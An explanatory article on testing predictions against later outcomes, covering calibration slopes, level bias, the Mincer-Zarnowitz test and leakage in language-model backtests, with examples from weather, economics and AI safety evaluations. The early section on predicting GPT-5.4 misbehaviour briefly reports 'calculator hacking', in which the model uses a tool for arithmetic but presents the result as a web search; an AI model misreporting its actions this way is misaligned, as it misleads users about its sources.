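# Checking AI predictions against later outcomes: calibration slopes and the detection of bias

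## What is needed to test a prediction against a later outcome

Forecast verification compares predictions with the outcomes that follow them. Meteorologists do it for rain, economists for recessions and inflation, and medical statisticians for a patient's risk of disease. Researchers now apply the same methods to forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make and to forecasts that people make about those systems. The basic unit is the prediction-outcome pair, which consists of a prediction recorded before anyone knew the outcome and the outcome measured later.

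If a forecaster states a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound, since a 20% chance should come true one time in five. Testing such forecasts requires many pairs of forecasts and outcomes. *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of tables that converts The Weather Channel's stated chances into observed frequencies, draws on 210,545 pairs. In the warm season, over lead times of one to nine days, rain followed a stated 30% on 29% of occasions, which is a close match. It followed a stated 20% on only 10% of occasions, half as often as forecast.

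Chatbot developers can also collect pairs of predictions and outcomes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, and only then looked at its behavior with real users. They predicted 11.5 replies with disallowed violent content per 100,000 and measured 13.7. They also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but presents the result as a web search, and measured 35.2. That one pair is enough to show the predicted rate was wrong, because the study drew on about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, too many for luck to explain a twentyfold gap. A single day's weather can't show in the same way that a forecast chance of rain was wrong.

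### Three meanings of "AI prediction"

People use the phrase "AI predictions" for at least three things, and the test runs differently on each.

Some predictions are forecasts by AI systems, such as the probability a language model returns when given a question about an election or an interest rate. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions, none of which has a known answer when a system submits its forecast. Because the questions are about ordinary events, researchers can collect hundreds of forecasts paired with outcomes.

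Others are forecasts about AI capability, usually made by people. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, mention one from the betting site Manifold Markets, where traders had argued since May 2023 over whether an AI would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. These outcomes come slowly. They also tend to be correlated, because one strong new model can raise scores on many benchmarks in the same month. Twenty forecasts may then provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

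Most safety evaluations, the tests that a developer runs on a model before release, are not forecasts. On one set of prompts that had drawn violent content from earlier models, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 16.9% of the time, while the measured rate in ordinary use was 13.7 per 100,000, or about 0.014%. Neither figure is an error, because the developer picked the prompts for their difficulty and never claimed that users would send the same mix. An evaluation becomes a forecast when the developer predicts a rate for real use, and Williams and colleagues present their method as a way to do this.

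*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan for the research group GovAI, proposes an intermediate approach in which a developer sees the results of one set of tests, predicts the results of a second set without running it, and is graded on the predictions. On yes-or-no questions, a score near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its test results carry over to new situations. This approach is fast because nobody has to release a model to get an outcome. But the outcome is still a test result, and a developer who predicts those well might still be bad at predicting what happens in real use.

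These kinds of prediction can overlap. For example, a language model that forecasts next year's benchmark scores is an AI making a prediction about AI capability. A record therefore has to state both who made the prediction and what counts as the outcome.

### Calibration, discrimination and level bias

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each prediction they make, the outcomes match that prediction on average. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, say more loosely that one can take a calibrated prediction at face value. The same idea applies to rates, so behaviours with a predicted rate near 10 per 100,000 should have measured rates that average about 10 per 100,000.

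Discrimination is how well predictions separate cases with high outcomes from cases with low ones, whatever scale the predictions use. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes a simple measure for yes-or-no outcomes, using patients as the cases. The measure is the percentage of all possible pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not in which the patient who had it was given the higher predicted risk. A value of 50% is no better than chance.

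Level bias is the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome. It shows only whether predictions are too high or too low overall.

The following invented forecasts show how the three differ. Over twenty days, ten mornings are cloudy and ten are clear. It rains after eight of the cloudy mornings and two of the clear ones, so it rains on half of all days. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better.

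| Forecaster | Cloudy mornings (rain on 80%) | Clear mornings (rain on 20%) | Level bias | Rainy day ranked above dry day (ties count half) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 20% | 0 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | 0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Dan | 100% | 40% | +20 points | 80% | 0.20 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he says 50% every day and it rains on half the days, but his forecasts can't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. Cleo ranks the days exactly as well as Ada does, and her average forecast is also right, but her numbers are badly calibrated. It stays dry on a fifth of the days when she says rain is certain, and it rains on a fifth of the days when she rules it out. Dan also ranks the days as well as Ada, but every forecast he makes is 20 percentage points too high.

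Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the Brier score into two parts that add up to the total. The first, which they call refinement, is the variation in outcomes among days that received the same forecast. It is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for Ada, Cleo and Dan, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Ben. The second is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Ada and Ben have no gap. Cleo is 20 points too high on cloudy mornings and 20 too low on clear ones, and Dan is 20 too high on both, so this part is 0.2² = 0.04 for each of them. Because squaring removes the sign of the gap, the Brier score does not distinguish Cleo's exaggerated differences from Dan's uniform excess, and the slope and mean error are needed as well.

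Calibration by itself deserves less credit than one might expect. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a failure to distinguish between days. Changing Cleo's 100% to 80% and her 0% to 20% would make her forecasts match Ada's, but Ben gives every day the same forecast, so changing its value would not sort his days.

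A good ranking is enough if a company only wants to know which of twenty misbehaviours to work on first, but it needs calibrated predictions to judge whether the expected number of incidents is tolerable. The medical article *Calibration* reports that systematic reviews found researchers checking discrimination, which is how well predictions rank patients by risk, far more often than calibration. Yet risk estimates can be too high for every patient even when the ranking is good.

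### What a usable record contains

Most old predictions are unsuitable for testing against later outcomes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts of ten years or more that he could score for a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. He found little he could score and listed the reasons. His difficulties and the precautions that Williams and colleagues took suggest what a record of a prediction should include.

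- A date, for the prediction and for the first look at the outcome. The OpenAI team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved their method, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first inspected the outcomes on April 21. The pairs quoted above use the later forecasts. They were blind to the outcome, then, but the team did not make them wholly before release, and only the dates let a reader see the difference.

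- A frozen prediction, with a number in it. A 1964 forecast held that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks what accuracy would count as reliable. Confidence needs a number too. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if she claimed 90%.

- An outcome defined in advance, including where the figure will come from. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000 looks precise, but the researchers who tried to check it found no source with figures for exactly that year. Economic statistics raise a subtler problem, since agencies revise them long after first publication. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* therefore scores recession and inflation forecasts against both the first release and the later revisions. Someone free to choose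 between the two afterwards could pick the kinder one.

- The same measuring procedure before and after. At OpenAI a language model with fixed instructions graded the simulated replies, and the team ran the same grader on real ones. Had they changed the grader in between, a gap between prediction and outcome could have come from the grader alone. The precaution has a limit. A grader that misses some kind of misbehaviour will miss it on both sides, and the two rates will then agree while both are too low.

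- A fixed measurement window. The OpenAI team chose days 7 to 21 after release. This matters more than it sounds, because in their data the typical category varied more within one model's period of use than it did between one model and the next. With a free choice of weeks, one could make a fair number of bad predictions look good.

- Every prediction, including the failures, and every correction. People who think long-range forecasting works tend to cite a few prescient examples, Muehlhauser observes, and people who think it hopeless cite a few disasters. A complete list prevents both. Without calculator hacking, the OpenAI record would look a good deal better than it is. The team also disclosed that they had registered one earlier rate as 74 per 100,000 when the true figure was 267.7, a slip that had favoured their own method.

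Muehlhauser would add a naive forecast for comparison, such as an extrapolation of the previous trend, because a forecaster can build an impressive record by answering easy questions. This takes little effort if someone writes down the naive forecast when the prediction is made.

### Why a good fit to past data is not enough

A method will often pass the calibration test automatically on the data used to fit it. This is a problem when a method is tested on existing outcomes to avoid waiting for new ones. For example, ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, produces errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with the fitted values, provided the model includes a constant term. On the data used for the fit, there is therefore no level bias, and the calibration slope (from a regression of outcomes on predictions) is exactly 1. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers.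 A model with a constant and nine columns of random numbers will generally fit ten past outcomes perfectly, but it will be no use for predicting the eleventh.

Backtesting, which forecasters have long used, helps. It means giving a method only the information available at some past date and asking it about events since then. This can work tolerably well for a simple formula, but it is much harder for a language model, because its training text or the web pages it searches may contain the answer. Even the choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 testing a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who notices that the question already has an answer in 2025 can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

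Even a small leak can distort the test. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leaked forecast as (1 − w) times the forecast the model would have made without the leak, plus w times the true outcome, where w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full recall). The leak multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without the leak was 40% and the event happened, giving a squared error of 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

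Studying the scores cannot reveal the leak either. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and past outcomes alone are compatible with a range of leakage, starting at zero, and that more questions do not narrow the range. The usual check is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. A model can show this pattern without a leak, because it legitimately has better information about times near its cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, where no leak was possible, four still did significantly better on the older of these questions.

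They still see some value in backtests. With outside information, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers, one can estimate the leak's effect on the score and subtract it, though the estimate depends on the assumption that the two models' performance would otherwise have changed in the same way over time. Waiting for new outcomes avoids that assumption but has its own drawbacks. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that every score has to wait for events to resolve, and that systems tested at different times answer different questions. The wait is about three weeks for a rate of misbehaviour in a popular chatbot, but it can be years for a forecast about AI capability, by which time the people who needed the answer may have already acted.

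## The slope and intercept of outcomes on predictions

A regression of outcomes on predictions can tell Cleo's exaggerated rain forecasts from Dan's uniformly high ones, which the Brier score could not do. It fits a straight line,

y = a + b × p

where p is the prediction and y is the outcome. The method of least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope b so that the squared vertical distances from the outcomes to the line add up to as little as possible. The solution is

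b = Cov(y, p) / Var(p) = r × SD(y) / SD(p)

a = average outcome − b × average prediction

The covariance, Cov(y, p), is the average product of each outcome's difference from the average outcome and the matching prediction's difference from the average prediction. The variance, Var(p), is the average squared difference between the predictions and their average, and the standard deviation, SD, is the square root of the variance. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of y and p, so the two expressions for b are equal.

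The expression with r shows that predictions should vary less than the outcomes unless the forecaster is perfect. Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. Her slope is 1 only if the standard deviation of her predictions is half that of the outcomes. If the two standard deviations are equal, her slope is 0.5.

For the rain forecasters, with everything in percentages, Ada has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Cleo has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 20. Dan has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −20. Ben has no slope, because he always says 50% and the formula would divide by zero. (For probabilities, analysts usually fit the line on the log-odds scale with a logistic regression, and read the slope in much the same way.)

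### Why calibration gives a slope of 1

In symbols, calibration is E[y | p] = p, where the left side stands for the average outcome at prediction p. Each outcome can then be written as y = p + e, where the error e averages zero whatever the prediction was. Since e averages zero overall, the average outcome equals the average prediction. Since it also averages zero at every value of p, it has no covariance with p, so

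Cov(y, p) = Cov(p, p) + Cov(e, p) = Var(p) + 0

and b = Var(p) / Var(p) = 1. The intercept is then the average outcome minus the average prediction, which is 0.

The reverse is not true. The table below compares the same four predictions with three sets of outcomes. Each outcome is the average of many cases, so chance can be ignored.

| Prediction | Outcome: predictions too spread out | Outcome: predictions too low | Outcome: curved |
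|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| **Slope** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Intercept** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Level bias** | +2.5 | −10 | 0 |
| **Mean squared error** | 37.5 | 100 | 25 |

In the curved column the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, yet every prediction is wrong by 5. The predictions are too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and these errors cancel out when a straight line is fitted to the outcomes. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 therefore rules out only miscalibration that a straight line can describe.

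The table also shows that the intercept does not measure the level bias. The intercept is 10 in two columns, but the predictions are 2.5 too high on average in one and 10 too low in the other. The intercept is the height of the line at a prediction of zero, which may be far from any actual prediction. The intercept equals the level bias with the sign reversed only when the slope is 1.

### Two meanings of "inflated"

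If the predictions run from 10 to 40 and the outcomes from 15 to 30, the predictions cover twice the range they should. The highest prediction is 10 too high and the lowest is 5 too low. The calibration slope is 0.5, and a slope below 1 is called inflation. Deflation is a slope above 1, which occurs when a forecaster stays too close to the middle and the outcomes vary more than she predicted.

Animal breeders use this statistic routinely. Yu, Fernando and Dekkers (2024), in *Use of the linear regression method to evaluate population accuracy of predictions*, regress animals' breeding values (their genetic worth for some trait) on earlier estimates of those values. They note that other geneticists have said the slope measures "dispersion" or "inflation". The slope matters to breeders because they keep the animals with the highest estimates. If it is below 1, those animals turn out worse on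 average than their estimates, and if it is above 1, they turn out better. The same is true for anyone who acts on the highest predictions in a list, at least if the predictions are right on average.

In everyday speech, though, an inflated prediction is one that is too high, and the slope doesn't measure that. Adding 10 to every prediction changes neither their variance nor their covariance with the outcomes, so b doesn't change. Dan's forecasts are inflated in the everyday sense but have a slope of 1. Predictions can even be too low on average and have a slope below 1, as some professional economists showed in the 1970s.

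### The Mincer-Zarnowitz test

With real data the slope and intercept never come out at exactly 1 and 0, so one needs a way to decide whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz described the standard method in 1969. They regressed outcomes on predictions and tested the hypothesis that a = 0 and b = 1 together. The test compares two sums of squared errors, one for the predictions as they stand and one for the fitted line:

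F = [(sum for the predictions − sum for the line) / 2] / [sum for the line / (n − 2)]

Here n is the number of prediction-outcome pairs. The fitted line always fits the outcomes at least as well as the predictions themselves do, because least squares could have chosen a = 0 and b = 1. A large F means the line fits so much better that the predictions probably contain a systematic error.

Testing the intercept and slope together matters because their estimates are correlated. When the predictions are mostly positive, a steeper line through the same points has a lower intercept. The data may then be consistent with an intercept of 0 at some other slope, and with a slope of 1 at some other intercept, but rule out an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1.

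Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the test to professional forecasters of the American economy. He used 42 consecutive quarterly surveys, from late 1968 to early 1979, and kept the 79 people who answered at least 12 of them. They forecast six variables for the current quarter and each of the next four: gross national product (GNP) in current dollars, GNP adjusted for prices ("real" GNP), the price level, unemployment, business inventories and spending on consumer durables.

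The test rejected 362 of the 2,350 series of forecasts, or 15.4%, when about 5% would be rejected by chance alone. Nearly half of the rejections were for price inflation. The rate for the other five variables together was 9.6%, which is higher than it should be but not alarming. These counts depend on the length of the record, because a forecaster with few answers can pass when there is too little data to reject the series. For price inflation, the test rejected 17% of the series from people who had answered fewer than 20 surveys and 76% of the series from those who had answered 20 or more.

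The table shows the direction of the errors for four of the variables. The level bias is the average over individual forecasters, in percentage points (per quarter for the three growth rates). The slope comes from regressing outcomes on the forecasters' average prediction.

| Variable | Level bias, current quarter | Level bias, four quarters ahead | Slope, current quarter | Slope, four quarters ahead |
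|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price inflation | −0.16 | −0.61 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Growth of real GNP | +0.04 | +0.53 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Growth of GNP in current dollars | −0.12 | −0.08 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.04 | −0.32 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Four quarters ahead, 99% of the forecasters underestimated price inflation and 98% overestimated real growth. These errors were large, given that prices rose by about 1.7% a quarter and real GNP by about 0.6%. The growth forecasts were too high, but their slope was above 1, so they varied too little. The price forecasts were too low, and their slope of 0.50 suggests that they also varied too much.

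The evidence for the level bias is much stronger than the evidence for the slopes. Each slope was estimated from about 40 quarters, and a true slope of 1 could have produced an estimate of 0.50 by chance. Zarnowitz attributes the failure of the price forecasts mainly to the intercept. The evidence for a slope above 1 in real growth is strongest for the current quarter and the next one, where he suspects that forecasters started from poor estimates of the economy's current state.

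Forecasts of growth in current-dollar GNP passed the test comfortably because two errors nearly cancelled. Growth in current dollars is roughly real growth plus price inflation, and the forecasters were too high on one and too low on the other. Passing the test on a total therefore doesn't show that the forecasts of its parts would pass.

Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error of the average forecasts into three parts:

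mean squared error = (level bias)² + (1 − b)² × Var(p) + variance of the outcomes around the line

In the invented example with a slope of 0.5, the level bias contributes 2.5² = 6.25, the slope contributes 0.5² × 125 = 31.25, and the last part is zero. In the curved example, the last part accounts for the whole 25. For the economists' forecasts of price inflation, level bias made up 31% of the squared error on average, rising from 15% for the current quarter to 45% four quarters ahead, while the slope made up only 2%. For the other five variables, 84% to 96% of the squared error was scatter around the line. Correcting the level and slope would therefore have left most of these forecasters' error in place.

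Averaging people's forecasts also raises the slope, and can turn forecasts that are individually too extreme into an average that is not extreme enough. For real growth four quarters ahead, the individual forecasters' slopes averaged 0.72, while the slope for their average forecast was 1.80. This is probably because errors peculiar to one forecaster increase the variance of her predictions, which is the denominator of the slope, but not their covariance with the outcome, which is the numerator. Averaging the forecasts of dozens of people cancels most of those errors, which reduces the variance and raises the slope.

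### Passing the test is not the same as forecasting well

One advantage of the test is that it can be run without knowing what information the forecasters had. But this also means a forecaster can pass while ignoring most of what she could have known, which is why Zarnowitz calls it a weak test. For example, someone who adds trivial variation to Ben's constant prediction of 50% would probably pass.

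Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two methods of forecasting the next day's variance in the returns of a stock-index future, using data from 2008 to the start of 2022. One method, HAR, uses price movements within each day. The other, GARCH, is a standard model. HAR scored better, with 1.775 against GARCH's 2.522 (lower is better). Yet the Mincer-Zarnowitz test rejected HAR (p = 0.001) and did not reject GARCH (p = 0.991).

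The explanation is that HAR's fault was small but detectable. Dimitriadis and Puke measure miscalibration by how much a fitted straight-line correction would improve the score. For HAR the improvement was 0.034, about 2% of its score, and fourteen years of daily data are enough to detect that. GARCH had almost no miscalibration but was much worse at telling turbulent days from calm ones. Forecasts of extreme losses showed the same pattern. Of three methods, the only one to pass read its forecast directly off the previous 250 trading days, and it had the worst score. Dimitriadis and Puke worry about banking rules that rely on calibration tests, because a regulator could reject a bank's best forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

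Evaluators should therefore check how large the fault is when predictions fail the test, and whether the predictions distinguish between cases at all when they pass.

### Why the direction of the regression matters

It is tempting to run the check the other way round. One picks out the cases that turned out high and asks whether the forecaster had predicted high values for them. This amounts to regressing predictions on outcomes, and the slope of that regression is

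Cov(y, p) / Var(y) = r × SD(p) / SD(y)

Multiplying the slope of outcomes on predictions, b, by the slope of predictions on outcomes gives r², the squared correlation, because the standard deviations cancel. For calibrated predictions b is 1, so the slope of predictions on outcomes is r². This is less than 1 unless the predictions are perfect, so a calibrated forecaster judged by this slope will look too timid.

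Ada's calibrated forecasts show how this happens. She said 80% on eight of the ten rainy days and 20% on the other two, so her average forecast for those days was (8 × 80 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 68%. Her average for the ten dry days was 32%. A critic could complain that the first average is too low and the second too high. The difference between them is 36 points, or 0.36, which is r² for her forecasts.

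Cleo's forecasts averaged 80% on the rainy days and 20% on the dry ones. Judged this way, she beats Ada by exaggerating.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket that sells about 10,000 items. Suppose its forecast of expected sales is perfectly calibrated for every item, and actual sales scatter around it by chance. If we select the items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast in the group was too high, because every item had a forecast above zero. The day's best sellers include many items that happened to sell more than expected, so their forecasts were too low on average. Both errors arise because we selected the items by their actual sales, not because the forecast was faulty.

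The forecast we should expect a good forecaster to have made, given an outcome, depends on what else she was forecasting. Bayes' rule weights each possible forecast by how common it is and how likely the outcome was under that forecast. Tichy observes that if a small dealer sells ten luxury cars in a day, the forecast was probably far too low, but if a supermarket sells the same number of bottles of orange juice, the forecast was probably too high.

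Selecting cases by their outcome also rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. If people check forecasts only after a financial crisis, a forecaster can look good by predicting a crisis every year, because nobody checks in the years without one. An AI developer that reviews only the misbehaviours that proved most common after release would make the same mistake, and would tend to conclude that its predictions were too low even if they were calibrated.

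One way to check predictions against outcomes is to group cases with similar predictions and average the outcomes within each group. Narrower groups show more detail, but each contains fewer cases, so its average is less reliable. Regressing outcomes on predictions avoids the need for groups but assumes a straight-line relationship.

### Log scales

Some quantities vary by factors of ten or a hundred, as rates of misbehaviour do. In an ordinary regression, one behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 conversations would outweigh a dozen that occur once or twice. The usual solution is to take logarithms of both the predictions and the outcomes and fit

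log y = a + b × log p

The slope now compares ratios. Suppose a developer predicts rates of 1, 4 and 16 per 100,000 for three behaviours and measures 3, 6 and 12. The predictions quadruple at each step, but the outcomes only double. Since 2 is 4 to the power 0.5, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that the outcomes also quadrupled at each step.

The intercept is harder to interpret because it depends on the unit. For these three behaviours, the fitted line amounts to y = 3 × √p. If the rates are given per million instead, the predictions are 10, 40 and 160, the outcomes are 30, 60 and 120, and the line is y = 9.5 × √p. In general, switching to a unit that makes every number k times larger adds (1 − b) × log k to the intercept, which is zero only if the slope, b, is 1. With any other slope, a log-scale intercept is therefore a poor guide to whether the predictions were too high or too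 low.

The mean log ratio, the average of log(p / y), does not have this problem. Here the ratios of prediction to outcome are 1/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2/3 in either unit, so the typical prediction was a third too low. The predicted and measured rates, however, both average 7 per 100,000, so there is no level bias on the ordinary scale. The ordinary average is the better choice for estimating the total number of incidents, while the mean log ratio shows how far off a typical prediction was.

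Predictions that are calibrated on the original scale may not be calibrated on the log scale, and vice versa. Suppose a prediction of 10 is followed equally often by outcomes of 5 and 15. The average outcome is 10, as predicted. But the ratios of prediction to outcome are 2 and 2/3, and their geometric mean is about 1.15, so on the log scale the prediction is about 15% too high on average.

Outcomes of zero are a further problem because zero has no logarithm. Dropping those cases means selecting by outcome, which makes the remaining predictions look too low. Adding a small constant keeps the cases in, but the slope may then depend on the constant.

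### Correcting predictions with the line

Linear recalibration corrects a new prediction p by replacing it with a + b × p, using values of a and b estimated from earlier pairs. In the invented example with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 10, a new prediction of 36 becomes 10 + 0.5 × 36 = 28. Predictions above 20 go down, those below 20 go up, and a prediction of 20 stays the same.

Correcting predictions with the fitted line removes the level-bias and slope parts of the squared error on the data used to fit it and leaves the scatter, but the correction may work less well on new data. As long as the slope is positive, the correction leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged, so it cannot improve discrimination. With probabilities, a straight line can give impossible values. A slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −25 points would turn a 90% chance into 110%, which is one reason for using log-odds.

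The economists' forecasts show how modest the benefit can be. For price inflation four quarters ahead, the line for the average forecast had an intercept of 1.08 and a slope of 0.50, so it would raise a forecast of 1% a quarter to 1.58%. That would have removed the level bias of the 1970s. But the line accounted for only about 3% of the variation in price inflation, so the corrected forecasts would still have been of little use for predicting which quarters would have higher inflation than others. And a correction that raises nearly every forecast helps only as long as inflation keeps turning out higher than forecast.

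### What a straight line misses

Gneiting and Resin describe an "unfocused" forecaster whose predictions have no level bias but are still miscalibrated. In a simple version, she knows the best possible prediction but adds or subtracts 0.75 at random before announcing it. If the best predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, her calibration slope is 1 / (1 + 0.75²) = 0.64.

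However, the average outcome plotted against her prediction follows a curve. When she announces 3, she has almost certainly added 0.75, because best predictions of 3.75 are much rarer than best predictions of 2.25. The average outcome is then about 2.27, but linear recalibration would replace her 3 with 1.92. When she announces 1, it is less clear whether she added or subtracted. The average outcome is then 0.52, but linear recalibration would replace her 1 with 0.64. The line shows that she exaggerates, but it corrects her extreme predictions too much and her moderate ones too little.

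Gneiting and Resin prefer isotonic regression, which assumes only that the average outcome does not fall as the prediction rises. The method sorts the pairs by prediction, and where an outcome is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. It repeats this until the outcomes never fall. For example, it changes outcomes of 12, 20, 16 and 40 to 12, 18, 18 and 40. A plot of the results against the original predictions is called a reliability diagram, and calibrated predictions lie close to its diagonal. In the curved example above, where the slope and intercept showed no error, the method returns 15, 15, 25 and 45, which reveals all four errors.

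Dimitriadis and Puke still choose a straight line. They argue that isotonic regression tends to fit noise, especially when the predictions are close to calibrated, and that no one has worked out its statistical behaviour well enough for the comparisons they want to make. They also expect the relationship to be nearly linear for reasonably good forecasts, and found no evidence of curvature in their data. Gneiting and Resin reply in effect that the ordering rule already prevents the worst overfitting.

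The choice between a straight line and a more flexible curve depends largely on the number of pairs. With four single cases whose outcomes happen to be in the same order as the predictions, isotonic regression returns the outcomes, so all chance variation counts as miscalibration. The Weather Channel's 210,545 forecasts are enough to trace a curve, and there would be little reason to force a line through them. With twenty rates of misbehaviour, one can probably estimate little more than a slope and a level bias, and a plot of the twenty points is the best available check on whether a straight line fits them.

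## Why a slope can mislead

Suppose someone tests twenty predictions and finds a calibration slope of 0.7. The forecaster may have exaggerated the differences between cases. But a calibrated forecaster can get the same slope by chance, or because of how someone chose the cases or measured the outcomes. Even a true slope below 1 may have a cause other than a mistaken belief.

### Too few cases

The standard error of the slope measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. For independent cases it is

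SE(b) ≈ residual SD / (SD(p) × √n)

where the residual SD is the standard deviation of the outcomes around the fitted line and n is the number of pairs. If the residual SD equals SD(p), twenty cases give a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22. About 95% of calibrated forecasters would then have slopes between 0.56 and 1.44, so a slope of 0.7 is weak evidence of inflation.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. If the true slope is 0.8, a test at the usual 5% level with twenty cases would detect the difference from 1 only about 15% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the difference of 0.2 has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires a standard error of 0.071 and so roughly 200 cases.

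Random errors in measuring the outcome increase the residual SD, but they don't bias the slope as long as they are unrelated to the predictions, because they then add nothing to the covariance between prediction and outcome. Measuring some outcomes twice shows how much of the scatter comes from measurement. If measurement error makes up half the residual variance, removing it would halve the number of cases needed to estimate the slope with the same precision.

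Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many medical studies are too small. For example, the developers of a model that predicts back pain intensity from brain scans and other measurements tested it on 53 people. Its predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in pain. At that level, estimating the slope to within 0.15 either way would take 258 people, or 400 if the predictions accounted for only 30%.

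They also simulated 100 studies of 100 covid patients each, using a model whose predicted risks were correct by construction. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb for yes-or-no outcomes is to include at least 100 people who had the outcome and 100 who did not. Riley and colleagues treat this as a starting point, because precision also depends on how much the predictions vary.

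*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) reports that the bank's longer-range forecasts differ little from one another and that their fitted line departs from the line of perfect forecasts. At one of these horizons, though, the two lines cross near the average forecast of 2.46%, so there is little sign of level bias. The standard error of the level bias is the standard deviation of the forecast errors divided by √n, which does not depend on the spread of the predictions, SD(p). When predictions are few or similar, the level bias may therefore be all one can estimate well.

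### Noise in the predictions

Random error in the predictions does bias the slope. A person may give a different answer on a different day, and a language model may give a different answer each time someone runs it. Suppose each prediction is p = s + u, where s is a calibrated signal and u is noise unrelated to the signal or the outcome. Like the errors peculiar to individual economists in Zarnowitz's study, the noise adds only to the variance of the predictions, so

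b = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u))

If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, the slope is 0.8.

The inflation is real, but it doesn't show that the forecaster believes the cases differ more than they do. The remedy depends on the cause, because averaging several answers to the same question removes much of the noise but not an exaggeration that all the answers share.

We can tell the two apart by repeating the predictions. *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on measurement error in medicine, shows that dividing the slope by the share of the predictor's variance that is not noise gives the slope without noise. The correlation between repeated measurements estimates that share. If a forecaster's slope is 0.6 and her repeated answers have a correlation of 0.8, her slope without noise would be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This is still below 1, so noise explains only part of the inflation.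 *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the correction is only approximate for yes-or-no outcomes in a logistic regression.

This correction helps diagnose the forecaster, but someone who will receive only one noisy answer per question should recalibrate with 0.6, because that slope describes the predictions she will actually get. Noise can also hide other faults. It makes a curved relationship look straighter, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*.

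The effect is different if the error in a prediction is related to the outcome, as when a language model has partly memorised the answer. The slope can be written as

b = 1 + Cov(p, y − p) / Var(p)

Zhang and Stadie show that a partial leak makes this covariance positive, while overconfidence makes it negative, so the two can cancel out. Cleo, for example, forecast a 100% chance of rain on cloudy mornings and 0% on clear ones, and had a slope of 0.6. If a leak moves each of her forecasts halfway towards the true outcome, she says 100% on eight days, all of them rainy, 0% on eight days, all of them dry, and 50% on the other four, two of them rainy. Her slope is now exactly 1, and she looks perfectly calibrated. A slope of 1 in a backtest is therefore no evidence that the model hadn't seen the answers.

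### Which cases enter the record

Selecting cases by their predictions, as animal breeders do, does not bias the slope if the relationship between predictions and outcomes is a straight line. If all the predictions are calibrated, those above 50% are too, so a regression on them alone should still give a slope of 1. The estimate will be less precise because the remaining predictions vary less.

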